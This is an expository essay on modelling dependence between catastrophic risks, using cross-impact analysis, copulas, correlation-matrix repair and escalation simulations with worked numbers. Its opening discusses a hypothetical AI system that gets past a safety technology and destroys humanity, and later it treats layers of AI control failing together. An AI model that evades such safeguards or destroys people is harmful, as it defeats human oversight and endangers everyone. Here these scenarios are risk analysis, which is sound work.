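In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a future in which a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI from becoming more capable. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further research in time. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that safety research can have a hidden drawback, because it makes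 such a ban less likely. They also accept that preventing any given accident may barely change the chance of a ban, and would avoid the harm from the accident.

A small disaster could also be evidence that the world is fragile, which should raise a forecaster's estimate of a larger one. The two effects are opposite, so they might cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, although neither is small. A modeller who enters them separately can see what happens if a ban turns out to be unlikely.

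Advanced AI is the most important example of prevention, since it could both cause a catastrophe and avert others. Let A be a catastrophe from AI and B an engineered pandemic. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI arrives this century. A has a 20% probability if it arrives and is impossible otherwise, so A's marginal probability is still 10%. Suppose also that the AI would improve medicine enough to cut B's probability from 3% to 1%. B's marginal probability falls to 2%, and total risk falls from 12.7% to 11.9%.

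On these invented numbers, AI still makes the century far more dangerous, with a total risk of 20.8% if it arrives and 3% if it doesn't. If A had a probability of 1% instead of 20%, the arrival of AI would lower the total from 3% to about 2%. Whether AI reduces existential risk overall therefore depends on whether it removes more risk from other hazards than it adds, which can't be worked out from a list of hazards alone.

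Prevention lowers the total here, so a negative coefficient in a correlation matrix would be a poor way to model it. With the marginals fixed at 10% and 3%, a negative correlation makes A and B coincide less often, which raises the total from 12.7% towards 13%.

### Layers of safety that fail together

In the fragile world, a positive correlation between A and B lowered total risk. Positively correlated failures of safety measures, however, raise the risk, since a catastrophe happens only if every measure fails.

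Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers that could protect humanity from AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity survives if any one layer works. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier layers have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

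The condition "once the earlier layers have failed" is easy to overlook. Suppose the modeller instead considers each layer separately and gives it a 50% chance of failing. Suppose also that the problem of controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each layer fails 80% of the time if it is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. Each layer still fails half the time on average. But the chance that all four fail is:

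0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.206

The chance that all four layers fail is 20.6%, more than three times the 6.25% it would be if each independently had a 50% chance of failing. The first layer does have a 50% chance, but its failure is a sign that the problem is hard, so the second layer's chance rises to 68%. If each earlier layer has failed, the third has a 76% chance and the fourth 79%. Someone who estimates 50% for all four may well have forgotten to update on the earlier failures.

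Dependence between the layers matters more when someone is more confident in each layer. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that if each of the four layers has a 10% chance of failing, the risk is one in ten thousand, though they consider such optimism inappropriate. If there were also a 1% chance that something would defeat all four layers at once, the risk would be at least a hundred times higher.

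There are good reasons to expect some shared failures. Cappelen and colleagues say the obstacles to the four layers are structurally independent. But they also say that a ban is hard to achieve because AI developers are in a race, and a race would presumably also leave less time to align and monitor AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models and infrastructure. They also point out that recovery may depend on the same institutions that are supposed to prevent a disaster. If so, a model that multiplies the probabilities of failed prevention and failed recovery as if they were independent would underestimate the risk.

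### Asking experts about pairs of events

The oldest systematic way to get numbers for dependence is cross-impact analysis, which asks experts how each event on a list would affect the others. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 to find out whether forecasts could be based on people's perceptions of how future events might interact. One of the first applications was *Future*, a game for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company, which gave away thousands of copies as promotional gifts. *The Use of Cross-Impact Matrices for Forecasting and Planning* (Rochberg, Gordon and Helmer, 1970) covered two of the more serious uses that soon followed.

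The analyst lists the same events along both sides of a table. Experts then estimate, as *Risk assessment at AGI companies* describes, how likely each event is by itself and how likely it would be if each of the other events occurred in turn. Ten risks require 10 estimates of the first kind and 90 of the second, compared with the 45 correlations in a matrix. The extra estimates let the analyst check whether an expert is consistent.

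Suppose an expert gives risk A a probability of 10% and risk B a probability of 3%, and says B's would rise to 7% if A happened. Both then happen with probability 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007, so A's probability if B happened must be 0.007 / 0.03, or about 23%. If the expert says 15%, at least one of the four answers is wrong. The probabilities of A and B also limit how high B's probability could be if A happened. It could not be 40%, because both would then happen in 4% of scenarios, and B happens in only 3%.

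For longer lists, analysts usually check consistency with a Monte Carlo simulation. In the classic procedure, the program picks an event at random and determines whether it happens. It then adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events according to the experts' answers and repeats this with another event. After many runs, the analyst compares how often each event happened with the probability the experts first gave it. The war example would fail this test if the experts had meant 3% as B's overall probability, because B would happen in 3.6% of runs.

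Answers that pass the test can still be wrong. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* found theoretical arguments that the method is accurate but no empirical studies, and warns that an exercise can take months. The method leaves some of the dependence undetermined because it covers only pairs of risks. For example, three events that each have a 50% probability can be independent in every pair and still never all happen together. If they were fully independent, the probability of all three happening would be 12.5%. A modeller with ten risks has to fill such gaps with an assumption.

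Some versions of cross-impact analysis avoid probabilities and ask experts to rate influences on a scale such as −3 to 3. These ratings are easier to give than probabilities but poorly suited to risk assessment. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, argue that a risk assessment normally aims for a conservative estimate, one that may be higher than the true risk but not lower. A score of 2 can't guarantee that because it doesn't correspond to a particular probability. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, also prefer probabilities when building scenarios.

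*Risk assessment at AGI companies* describes a 2023 study in which Kilian and colleagues used cross-impact analysis to study the future of AI. They found four clusters of possible futures, each with different risks. One cluster had slow progress and isolated nations, and another had fast progress centralised outside the West. A modeller could reasonably use such clusters as the common causes in a simulation, but would still need the probability of each cluster and of each catastrophe within it.

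### Conditional forecasts and history

A modeller can also ask forecasters directly about the few relations that matter most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that risk would change if language models reached various levels of ability, or if various safeguards were in place. The experts expected a substantial increase if the models passed certain performance tests. A simulation can use these answers with little change, as one probability of an epidemic for each state of AI. But 100,000 deaths is far below extinction, so the answers cover only the first step towards it.

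Modelers have to choose which events to condition their probabilities on. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people to build "conditional trees", diagrams that link an outcome such as a catastrophe from AI to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The trees give forecasters nearer-term events to think about, but someone still has to supply the probabilities on the branches.

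A conditional forecast can't by itself distinguish escalation from a common cause. If B's probability rises from 3% to 7% when A happens, A may have caused the extra danger, or it may only be evidence that the world was already fragile. To find out which, the modeller should also ask how likely B would be if someone reliably prevented A. The answer is still 3% if A is only evidence of fragility, because preventing A leaves the fragility in place, but it is lower if A sometimes causes B.

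History is useful mainly for showing that a mechanism is possible. The 1918 influenza pandemic spread with troop movements in the First World War, so a link between war and disease isn't speculative. But there is too little history to measure how strong such links are for existential risks. If A and B have probabilities of 10% and 3% per century, fifty centuries of written history would contain an average of 0.15 double catastrophes if the risks were independent, and 0.35 in the fragile-world model. In both cases, the most likely number is zero. If the catastrophes were extinctions, we couldn't observe them in our past at all, because we wouldn't exist if one had happened.

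### Correlated forecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high, and the Forecasting Research Institute calls their predictions "highly correlated across topics". That correlation measures how forecasters differ from one another, not how catastrophes depend on one another, so it is not evidence for the correlations in the matrix.

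The correlation between forecasters' estimates of two risks doesn't measure how strongly they think the risks depend on each other. If one forecaster gives A 30% and B 11%, and four others give A 5% and B 1%, their estimates have a correlation of 1, yet all five may believe that A and B are independent. If five forecasters instead each give A 10% and B 3% because they accept the fragile-world model, their estimates don't vary and so show no correlation, although all five think that catastrophes cluster. Entering a correlation of 1 between A and B in the simulation would also be wrong because, at probabilities of 10% and 3%, the highest possible correlation is 0.53.

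The disagreement among the first five forecasters is still useful as a measure of shared ignorance. Suppose the program picks one of them at random for each scenario and uses both of that person's estimates. It then draws 30% for A and 11% for B a fifth of the time, and 5% and 1% otherwise, which reproduces the fragile-world table exactly. The two estimates are perfectly correlated across forecasters, but the resulting correlation between the events is only 0.08. If the program picked a forecaster separately for each risk, the events would be uncorrelated.

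This works only if the pessimists and optimists disagree about something real that affects several risks, such as how well institutions cope with new technology. They may instead differ only in temperament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely changed the views of either the specialists or the generalists, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They think this fits confirmation bias better than an even weighing of evidence. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were.

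The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could mean that a general tendency to pessimism inflated the higher estimates, but people who are good at predicting others' answers aren't necessarily right about extinction. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. All 38 were short-range questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy, so they can't show whether the pessimists overestimated every risk or were right about them all.

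## Turning a correlation matrix into scenarios

A correlation matrix only describes how risks are related, so a program needs a way to generate events that follow it. The usual method is a Gaussian copula. The program draws correlated hidden numbers from a bell curve, one for each risk, and counts a risk as having happened if its number is low enough.

### One draw, step by step

Take risks A and B, with probabilities of 10% and 3%, and a latent correlation of 0.6 between their hidden numbers.

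1. Write the latent matrix. It has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 in the other two cells.
2. Factor the matrix. A procedure called Cholesky factoring finds a triangular table that gives back the matrix when multiplied by its own transpose. Here its rows are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).
3. Draw one independent number per risk, *z*₁ and *e*, from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
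4. Mix the draws using the rows of the table. A's hidden number is *z*₁, and B's is *z*₂ = 0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*e*.
5. Compare each hidden number with its threshold, which is −1.28 for A and −1.88 for B. A tenth of the bell curve lies below −1.28 and 3% lies below −1.88.

Suppose *z*₁ = −1.5 and *e* = −1.3. A happens, because −1.5 is below −1.28. B's hidden number is 0.6 × (−1.5) + 0.8 × (−1.3) = −1.94, which is below −1.88, so B happens too. If the risks had been independent, B's hidden number would have been −1.3 and B would not have happened.

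The 0.8 comes from √(1 − 0.6²). It keeps the standard deviation of *z*₂ at 1, so B still happens in 3% of scenarios no matter how strongly it depends on A.

The simulation of independent risks drew a number between 0 and 1 for each event and checked whether it was below the event's probability. The Gaussian copula method is equivalent. About 6.7% of the bell curve lies below −1.5 and 2.6% lies below −1.94, so drawing −1.5 for A and −1.94 for B corresponds to drawing 0.067 and 0.026. The copula is the joint distribution of these two converted numbers. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but they tend to be low together.

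Over many draws, both events occur in about 1.6% of scenarios, and total risk is 10% + 3% − 1.6% = 11.4%. Other latent correlations give these results:

| Latent correlation | Both happen | B's probability if A happens | Event correlation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3% | 0 | 12.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 7% | 0.08 | 12.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 16% | 0.26 | 11.4% |
| 0.8 | 2.4% | 24% | 0.40 | 10.6% |
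| 1 | 3% | 30% | 0.53 | 10% |

The steps are the same for ten risks, except that the triangular table has ten rows and the last risk mixes ten draws.

### Latent and event correlations

In the fragile-world model, A and B had an event correlation of 0.08. The table shows that a latent correlation of about 0.25 reproduces this. A modeller who put 0.08 in the latent matrix would get both catastrophes in 0.4% of scenarios instead of 0.7%.

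Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, measured the effect of mistakenly entering the desired correlations between events as latent correlations. For three events with target correlations of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the simulated correlations averaged 0.05, 0.21 and 0.57 over 1,000 runs of 10,000 scenarios each.

The remedy is to find, for each pair of risks, the latent correlation that produces the intended event correlation. Wong and Ben Chaouch show that the event correlation always rises with the latent correlation, so at most one value can work. The search can also start from a conditional probability. For example, if B's probability rises from 3% to 7% when A happens, the search gives the same latent correlation of 0.25.

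Some event correlations are out of reach, such as anything above 0.53 for A and B. Two events reach their limit when the rarer one happens only alongside the other, so that the probability of both equals the probability of the rarer. If *p* is the larger probability and *q* the smaller, this gives:

highest correlation = (q − pq) / √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)] = √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

Two events can have a correlation of 1 only if their probabilities are equal, and the maximum falls quickly as the probabilities move apart. For probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, Ord's figures for AI and nuclear war, the maximum is 0.095. If an expert gives these two risks a correlation of 0.3, no set of scenarios with those probabilities can match it as an event correlation.

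A program would still accept 0.3 as a latent correlation. An AI catastrophe would then occur in about 39% of the scenarios with a nuclear catastrophe, up from 10% under independence, and the correlation between the two events would be 0.03. The expert may have meant something like this, but the modeller should ask, since few people have an intuition for correlations between latent normal variables.

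### Matrices that can't exist

Even if every entry is reasonable by itself, the whole matrix may be impossible. Suppose an expert gives a latent correlation of 0.8 for risks 1 and 2, 0.8 for risks 1 and 3, and −0.2 for risks 2 and 3. If risk 1's hidden number moves closely with the other two, those two can't tend to move in opposite directions.

A matrix is valid if no weighted sum of the hidden numbers has a negative variance, a property that mathematicians call positive semidefinite. For three risks with entries between −1 and 1, it is enough to check that the determinant isn't negative:

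1 + 2(0.8)(0.8)(−0.2) − 0.8² − 0.8² − (−0.2)² = −0.576

The problem appears during Cholesky factoring. The first two rows of the triangular matrix are (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). The third row must begin with 0.8 and −1.4 to give the right correlations. Its last entry would then be √(1 − 0.64 − 1.96), or √(−1.6), which is not a real number, so standard software stops with an error.

An invalid matrix is easier to produce when there are more risks. A matrix for *n* risks needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 correlations, so ten risks need 45 and 23 risks need 253. *Correlation Matrices in High Dimensions* (Hansen, 2026) gives a formula for the share of all possible matrices that are valid. If each correlation is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, about 62% of matrices are valid for three risks, but only about 2 in 100 trillion are valid for ten.

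Experts don't choose correlations at random, so their matrices are much more likely to be valid. Hansen notes that a matrix is always valid if no off-diagonal entry is larger in size than 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.11 for ten risks and 0.045 for 23. Stronger correlations have to be consistent with one another, and an expert who considers one pair at a time can't check that they are.

Real data can also produce an invalid correlation matrix. *On near and the nearest correlation matrix* (2013) calculates correlations between four Dutch stocks and the euro-dollar exchange rate over six days. Leaving out the last day for just one pair made the matrix invalid.

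The three events in Wong and Ben Chaouch's example have probabilities of 20%, 70% and 60%. Each of the three target correlations is attainable alone, but together they are incompatible. Under those targets, the 20% event happens without the 60% event in only 0.16% of scenarios, and the 60% event happens without the 70% event in only 0.04%. The 20% event can therefore happen without the 70% event in at most 0.2% of scenarios, but the target correlation of 0.1 between those two requires 4.2%. Wong and Ben Chaouch use the example to show that the latent matrix is invalid, which is true, but no copula or other method could produce events that meet all three targets.

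### What repair does to the expert's judgments

The standard repair is to replace an invalid matrix with the nearest valid one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the entries. The nearPD function in the statistical language R does this, and *Generation of Multivariate Discrete Data* (2026) recommends using it after checking that each pair's correlation is attainable. The calculation is quick, and *Projection methods in conic optimization* (2011) reports that computers could already handle matrices for 5,000 variables.

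In the nearest valid matrix for the three risks above, the correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.2 become 0.67, 0.67 and −0.10. The expert may have been confident about the two strong correlations and only guessing at the third, but the repair changes all three. If risks 1 and 2 were A and B, the chance of both happening would fall from 2.4% to 1.9%.

If the two values of 0.8 are right, the third correlation must be at least 0.28, so the expert got its sign wrong. The modeller should ask the expert about the inconsistency, but may not notice it if a program repairs the matrix without a warning.

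Hansen gives a reason to be more optimistic about repair. If the expert's matrix is a valid "true" matrix plus errors, repairing it never increases the sum of squared errors. But individual entries can get worse. If the true correlations were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, the repair would reduce the total error but make two correct entries wrong.

Hansen also proves that repair removes almost all of the error in a very large matrix, provided the errors are random and independent. This is little help with ten or 23 risks, because if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the leading term of Hansen's bound guarantees an improvement only above about 400 risks. An expert's errors also probably aren't independent. Someone who thinks everything is connected will overstate most of the correlations, and repair can leave that kind of error in place.

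It is better to avoid an invalid matrix in the first place. *Generating Correlation Matrices Based on the Boundaries of Their Coefficients* (Numpacharoen and Atsawarungruangkit, 2012) gives a method for calculating the range of valid values for each entry, given the earlier ones. A program could show this range to the expert before each question. If the first two answers were both 0.8, the third would have to lie between 0.28 and 1.

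Another option is to ask the expert only about the pairs they understand. This leaves gaps in the matrix, a problem insurers also face when they must meet capital requirements without knowing all the correlations between their lines of business. Georgescu, Higham and Peters (2018), in *Explicit solutions to correlation matrix completion problems*, fill the gaps with the values that make the determinant as large as possible. If risk 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with both risk 2 and risk 3, the missing correlation between risks 2 and 3 is set to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which treats them as related only through risk 1. A model built from named common causes never needs its correlation matrix repaired, because the correlations follow from the causes.

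Wong and Ben Chaouch treat the probability of every combination of events as an unknown, without using hidden numbers. They then use linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to find values that match the expert's probabilities and correlations. If no such values exist, the method proves it. Ten risks have 1,024 combinations, which are easy to handle, but 23 risks have more than eight million.

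Usually there are many solutions. With ten risks, Wong and Ben Chaouch show that if any solution exists, there is one that uses at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations. A simulation could therefore match every number the expert gave while assigning zero probability to most combinations. As in cross-impact analysis, answers about pairs of risks don't fully determine the probability of every combination. Here the rest depends on the modeller's choice of method, which therefore affects total risk.

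### Tail dependence

Critics of the Gaussian copula think it makes extreme events, such as catastrophes, coincide too rarely. They usually measure this with tail dependence. If one risk's hidden number is in the lowest 1% of its possible values, there is some probability that the other risk's number is in its own lowest 1%. Tail dependence is the value this probability approaches as the 1% shrinks towards zero.

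For a Gaussian copula it is zero for any correlation below 1. The main alternative is the t copula, which replaces the bell curve with Student's t distribution, a similar curve on which extreme values are more common. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much more common they are, with lower values giving heavier tails. An R help page on Quantargo lists the tail dependence of many copulas. For a t copula with *ν* degrees of freedom and correlation *r*, the formula is:

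tail dependence = 2 × T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − r) / (1 + r)])

Here T is the share of a t distribution with *ν* + 1 degrees of freedom that lies below the number in brackets. With *ν* = 4 and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 0.25.

For two equally likely risks with a latent correlation of 0.5, these are the chances that one happens if the other does:

| Probability of each risk | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
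|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.3% | 26% |

*Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that variables with zero tail dependence can still be dependent. Take nuclear war and climate change, at Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 each, with a latent correlation of 0.5. Under the Gaussian copula, the chance of both is about 1 in 18,000, and the second risk is 54 times as likely once the first has happened. Under the t copula, the chance of both is about 1 in 3,800, roughly five times as high.

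The choice of copula matters much less for more probable risks. If A and B keep their latent correlation of 0.6, switching to the t copula raises the chance that both occur from 1.6% to 1.9% and lowers total risk from 11.4% to 11.1%.

To use a t copula, the program draws the correlated normal numbers as before and then divides all of them by one shared random number. For 4 degrees of freedom, this divisor is √(*W*/4), where *W* is the sum of the squares of four more independent normal draws. The thresholds become −1.53 for A and −2.60 for B. In the worked draw, the hidden numbers were −1.5 and −1.94, so neither event happens if the divisor is 1, but a divisor of 0.5 changes them to −3.0 and −3.88, and both events happen.

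The shared divisor works a little like the fragile world, because a low value makes every hidden number more extreme at once, so risks with a correlation of zero are no longer independent. If A and B have a latent correlation of zero in a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom, both happen in 0.66% of scenarios, more than twice the 0.3% for independent risks. This dependence is a poor assumption for asteroid impacts and AI, which have no reason to coincide. In *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, Demarta and McNeil construct a "grouped" version that allows more variety in how the variables depend on one another.

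In *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) say their results encourage replacing the Gaussian copula with ones that have more tail dependence. For a single pair of yes-or-no risks, though, the type of copula doesn't matter in itself, because it determines only how often both happen. A modeller could get the t copula's 1 in 3,800 from a Gaussian copula by raising the latent correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. The type matters when the modeller fixes the latent correlation without checking the joint probability it implies, or when there are three or more risks. Because there are no data on joint extremes to guide the choice of the t copula's degrees of freedom, it makes more sense to ask experts for conditional probabilities and choose settings that match them.

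### The credit-derivatives failure

The Gaussian copula's best-known failure came in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had pooled thousands of mortgages and other loans and sold the income in slices. The lowest slice absorbed the first losses, and the top slice lost money only if a large share of the loans defaulted. The top slice's value depended on how likely the loans were to default together. Analysts commonly estimated this with a Gaussian copula.

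*Transport Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2020), a paper on statistical methods, mentions in passing that people see the Gaussian dependence structure as one of the leading causes of the crisis. The mathematical objection to that structure is sound. *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) rejects the Gaussian copula for studying how one institution's distress affects the financial system, because it makes sufficiently extreme losses look independent at any correlation below 1. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann had already warned before the crisis, in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (1999), that common beliefs about correlation fail outside the normal distribution and its close relatives.

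But bad inputs could have done the same damage, so the failure doesn't show that the shape of the copula was the main problem. Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5% chance of defaulting, and the top slice loses money if more than a fifth of them default. With a latent correlation of 0.1 between every pair of loans, a Gaussian copula puts the probability of such a loss at 0.4%. If the correlation is really 0.3, the probability is 4.3%. If the correlation is 0.1 but each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting, it is 6.3%. Either error understates the probability of a loss by more than a factor of ten, even with the same copula. When house prices fell across the United States, defaults became both more common and more correlated, so we can't use the crisis to separate these explanations.

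Investors in the top slice underestimated how many loans could fail together. In a model of existential risk, the same mistake would make the joint probability of A and B too low but total risk slightly too high. The investors' mistake is closer to understating the dependence between layers of safety, which makes humanity look safer than it is. Banks could also check their models against market prices and records of past defaults. A modeller of existential risk has neither, so a similar error could go unnoticed indefinitely.

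### Copulas and Markov chains for AI

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. They list copulas among the methods that could help. Their co-author Elija Perrier tried copulas in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, which simulates an imaginary delivery company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier compares the company without AI, with AI only in the warehouse, and with AI at every stage. He assumes that AI usually does better than the method it replaces but has a small chance, around 2% in the warehouse, of failing badly.

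He simulates the company in two ways. One uses a Gaussian copula, with a moderate correlation between forecasting errors and picking times and a weaker one between picking and delivery. The other uses a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are normal operation, minor failure and major failure, and AI changes the probabilities of moving between them. These are the results, in arbitrary units of cost or time:

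| | No AI | AI in warehouse | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: average total | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Copula: chance of a total above 30 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Copula: average of the worst 5% | 50 | 45 | 63 |
| Markov chain: average total | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Markov chain: chance of a total above 100 | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Markov chain: average of the worst 5% | 130 | 166 | 211 |

In the copula model, using AI everywhere makes large total losses rarer but the worst ones more severe. In the Markov chain, it makes everything worse. The two models use different units and thresholds, so their numbers aren't comparable, but even the direction of AI's effect on the chance of a large loss differs between them. All of the inputs are invented, so this difference reflects each model's assumptions and isn't evidence about AI.

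Some of the copula model's inputs are also odd. The average total without AI, 13.0, is the sum of an average forecasting error of 0, a picking time of 10 and a delivery time of about 3. The model seems to add a percentage error to two times, so an error in one direction makes the total look better. The rare "extreme" forecasting errors for AI average only 3.7, while its ordinary errors average about 8 in size. The example is useful for showing how to set up such a simulation, but its results shouldn't inform anyone's view of AI.

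Perrier's more original proposal is to deal with the shortage of AI failure records by starting from a "lookalike", a distribution taken from a similar process. For an AI system that picks goods, the modeller could use picking times from older warehouse robots and add a small probability, chosen by experts, of extreme failure. As the AI system produces its own records, the modeller would refit the distribution and test whether its shape still suits the data.

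This is sensible for warehouses, where new data arrives every day. But no other event closely resembles an existential catastrophe, and no one would survive one to use the data that would correct a bad choice. A modeller could borrow from smaller disasters, such as industrial accidents or ordinary pandemics, but would have to guess the most important part, which is how the pattern changes at the scale of extinction.

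Perrier also suggests using a large language model to generate observations when real ones are scarce, then adjusting the lookalike distribution until it fits them. A good fit would show only that the distribution matches the language model's output. Kauk suspects that the language model's estimates of extinction risk come from the same published opinions that the experts have read. If the generated observations do too, they would raise confidence in the distribution without providing new evidence.

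## Simulating escalation over time

A program that simulates the century year by year can represent a war in 2050 that makes the following decade more dangerous. Each event changes the hazard rates of the others, and these changes fade as the world recovers. A copula can't represent this because it draws all the events in a scenario at once.

The modeller supplies a baseline hazard rate for each risk, a multiplier for each link between two risks, and a recovery time for how long each multiplier lasts. The update rule is:

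hazard rate this year = baseline × the multipliers of all events from which the world hasn't yet recovered

Each scenario starts in year 1 with no events under way, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Calculate every risk's hazard rate for the year.
2. Draw a random number for each risk, as before, to decide whether the event happens this year.
3. If the event is one that ends humanity, record the year and stop the scenario.
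4. If it is survivable, start its recovery clock. Move every clock that is already running forward by a year.
5. Go to the next year, and stop after year 100.

Ten risks allow 90 possible links, counting each direction separately, since war can affect pandemics without pandemics affecting war. A modeller will want to leave most of them out. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) is one source of links to include. It lists armed conflicts, deadly pandemics, volcanic gases and nuclear agents among the hazards that can escalate, and climate change as an amplifier of other hazards.

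### A war followed by a pandemic

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a great-power war has a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and a pandemic that ends humanity has a rate of 0.03%. For ten years after a war, the pandemic's rate is five times as high, at 0.15%, perhaps because the war has wrecked health systems and left stocks of biological weapons behind.

In one scenario, the draw for war in year 31 is 0.003. This is below 0.005, so a war breaks out and raises the pandemic's hazard rate to 0.0015 from year 32 to year 41. In year 36 the draw for the pandemic is 0.0011, which is below 0.0015, so humanity dies out. The same draw would not have caused extinction in peacetime, when the hazard rate is 0.0003.

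Without the link, the probability of the pandemic over the century is 1 − 0.9997^100, or 3.0%. With the link, it is about 3.5%, so roughly 53 more scenarios in every 10,000 end in extinction. The increase is small because an average century has fewer than five years that fall within a decade after a war. After a war, however, the chance of the pandemic over the next ten years is 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

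A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. A century contains 0.5 wars on average, and each raises the annual risk by 0.12 percentage points for ten years, so the extra risk is 0.5 × 10 × 0.12 = 0.6 points. The true increase is a little smaller, mainly because some of these ten-year periods overlap or run past the end of the century.

The 0.03% has to be a peacetime rate, or the multiplier would count the effect of war twice.

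### Multiplier and recovery time

The next table gives the pandemic's probability over the century for other multipliers and recovery times. The hazard rate of war stays at 0.5%, and every entry would be 3.0% if the two risks were not linked.

| Multiplier after a war | 10 years to recover | 30 years to recover | No recovery this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
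| 10 | 4.1% | 5.9% | 8.0% |

War therefore adds between 0.1 and 5 percentage points, depending on how much it raises the hazard rate and for how long, neither of which anyone has measured. Different combinations can give similar totals. Doubling the rate for forty years gives 3.4%, almost the same as multiplying it by five for ten years, but the two cases call for different policies. Speeding up recovery by ten years would remove all of the extra risk if the increase lasts ten years, but only about a fifth of it if the increase lasts forty.

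There have been enough wars to make a reasonable guess at how often they happen, but the multiplier is much harder to estimate. If the invented rates were exactly right, a terminal pandemic would strike in the decade after a war only about once in 14,000 years, so written history would probably contain no examples even if humanity could survive them.

The available evidence on recovery times comes from much smaller disasters. Undheim and Ahmad (2024) cite research on wars between 1970 and 2008, after which foreign investment took 1 to 19 years to recover, with an average of 4.5. In the example, recovery times of 1 and 19 years give pandemic risks of 3.0% and 3.9%, respectively. But those wars left most of the world intact, so foreigners still had money to invest. After a war between great powers, very few foreign investors might remain, and recovery could take far longer than 19 years.

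### A network of risks fitted to history

Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, used real events to estimate the strength of escalation for risks much milder than extinction, such as liquidity crises, cyber attacks and water shortages. Each risk in their model alternates between inactive and active. They compare the risks to houses in a city, where some catch fire by themselves, others catch fire from burning neighbours, and the owners eventually rebuild.

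The inputs came from the World Economic Forum's 2013 report on global risks, for which more than 1,000 experts rated the likelihood of 50 risks over the next decade on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts also named pairs of risks that influence each other. Szymanski and colleagues linked two risks if at least one expert had named the pair, which gave 515 links out of a possible 1,225. They then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide which of the 50 risks were active in each month from 2000 to 2012.

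Thirteen years of data can't support a separate estimate for each of 515 links, so the model has only three parameters to fit. It first converts a risk's average rating to a number *p* between 0 and 1, so that a rating of 3 becomes 0.5. The monthly probabilities are then:

starting without outside influence = 1 − (1 − p)^α

starting because of one active neighbour = 1 − (1 − p)^β

continuing, if already active = 1 − (1 − p)^γ

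*Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* (Lin, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017) gives the fitted values as α = 0.003038, β = 0.00117 and γ = 3.5561. An inactive risk with a rating of 3 therefore has a 0.21% chance each month of starting by itself, plus about 0.08% for each active neighbour. Once active, it has a 91.5% chance of continuing into the next month, so it lasts about a year on average.

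Dividing β by α gives 0.385, which means that each active neighbour adds nearly 40% of a risk's own baseline to its hazard rate. These increases add together instead of multiplying, so it would take about ten active neighbours to produce the fivefold increase in the war example. The 0.385 ratio is an average over all 515 links, including links between economic risks that have little to do with survival, so a modeller can't use it to determine how much war affects pandemics.

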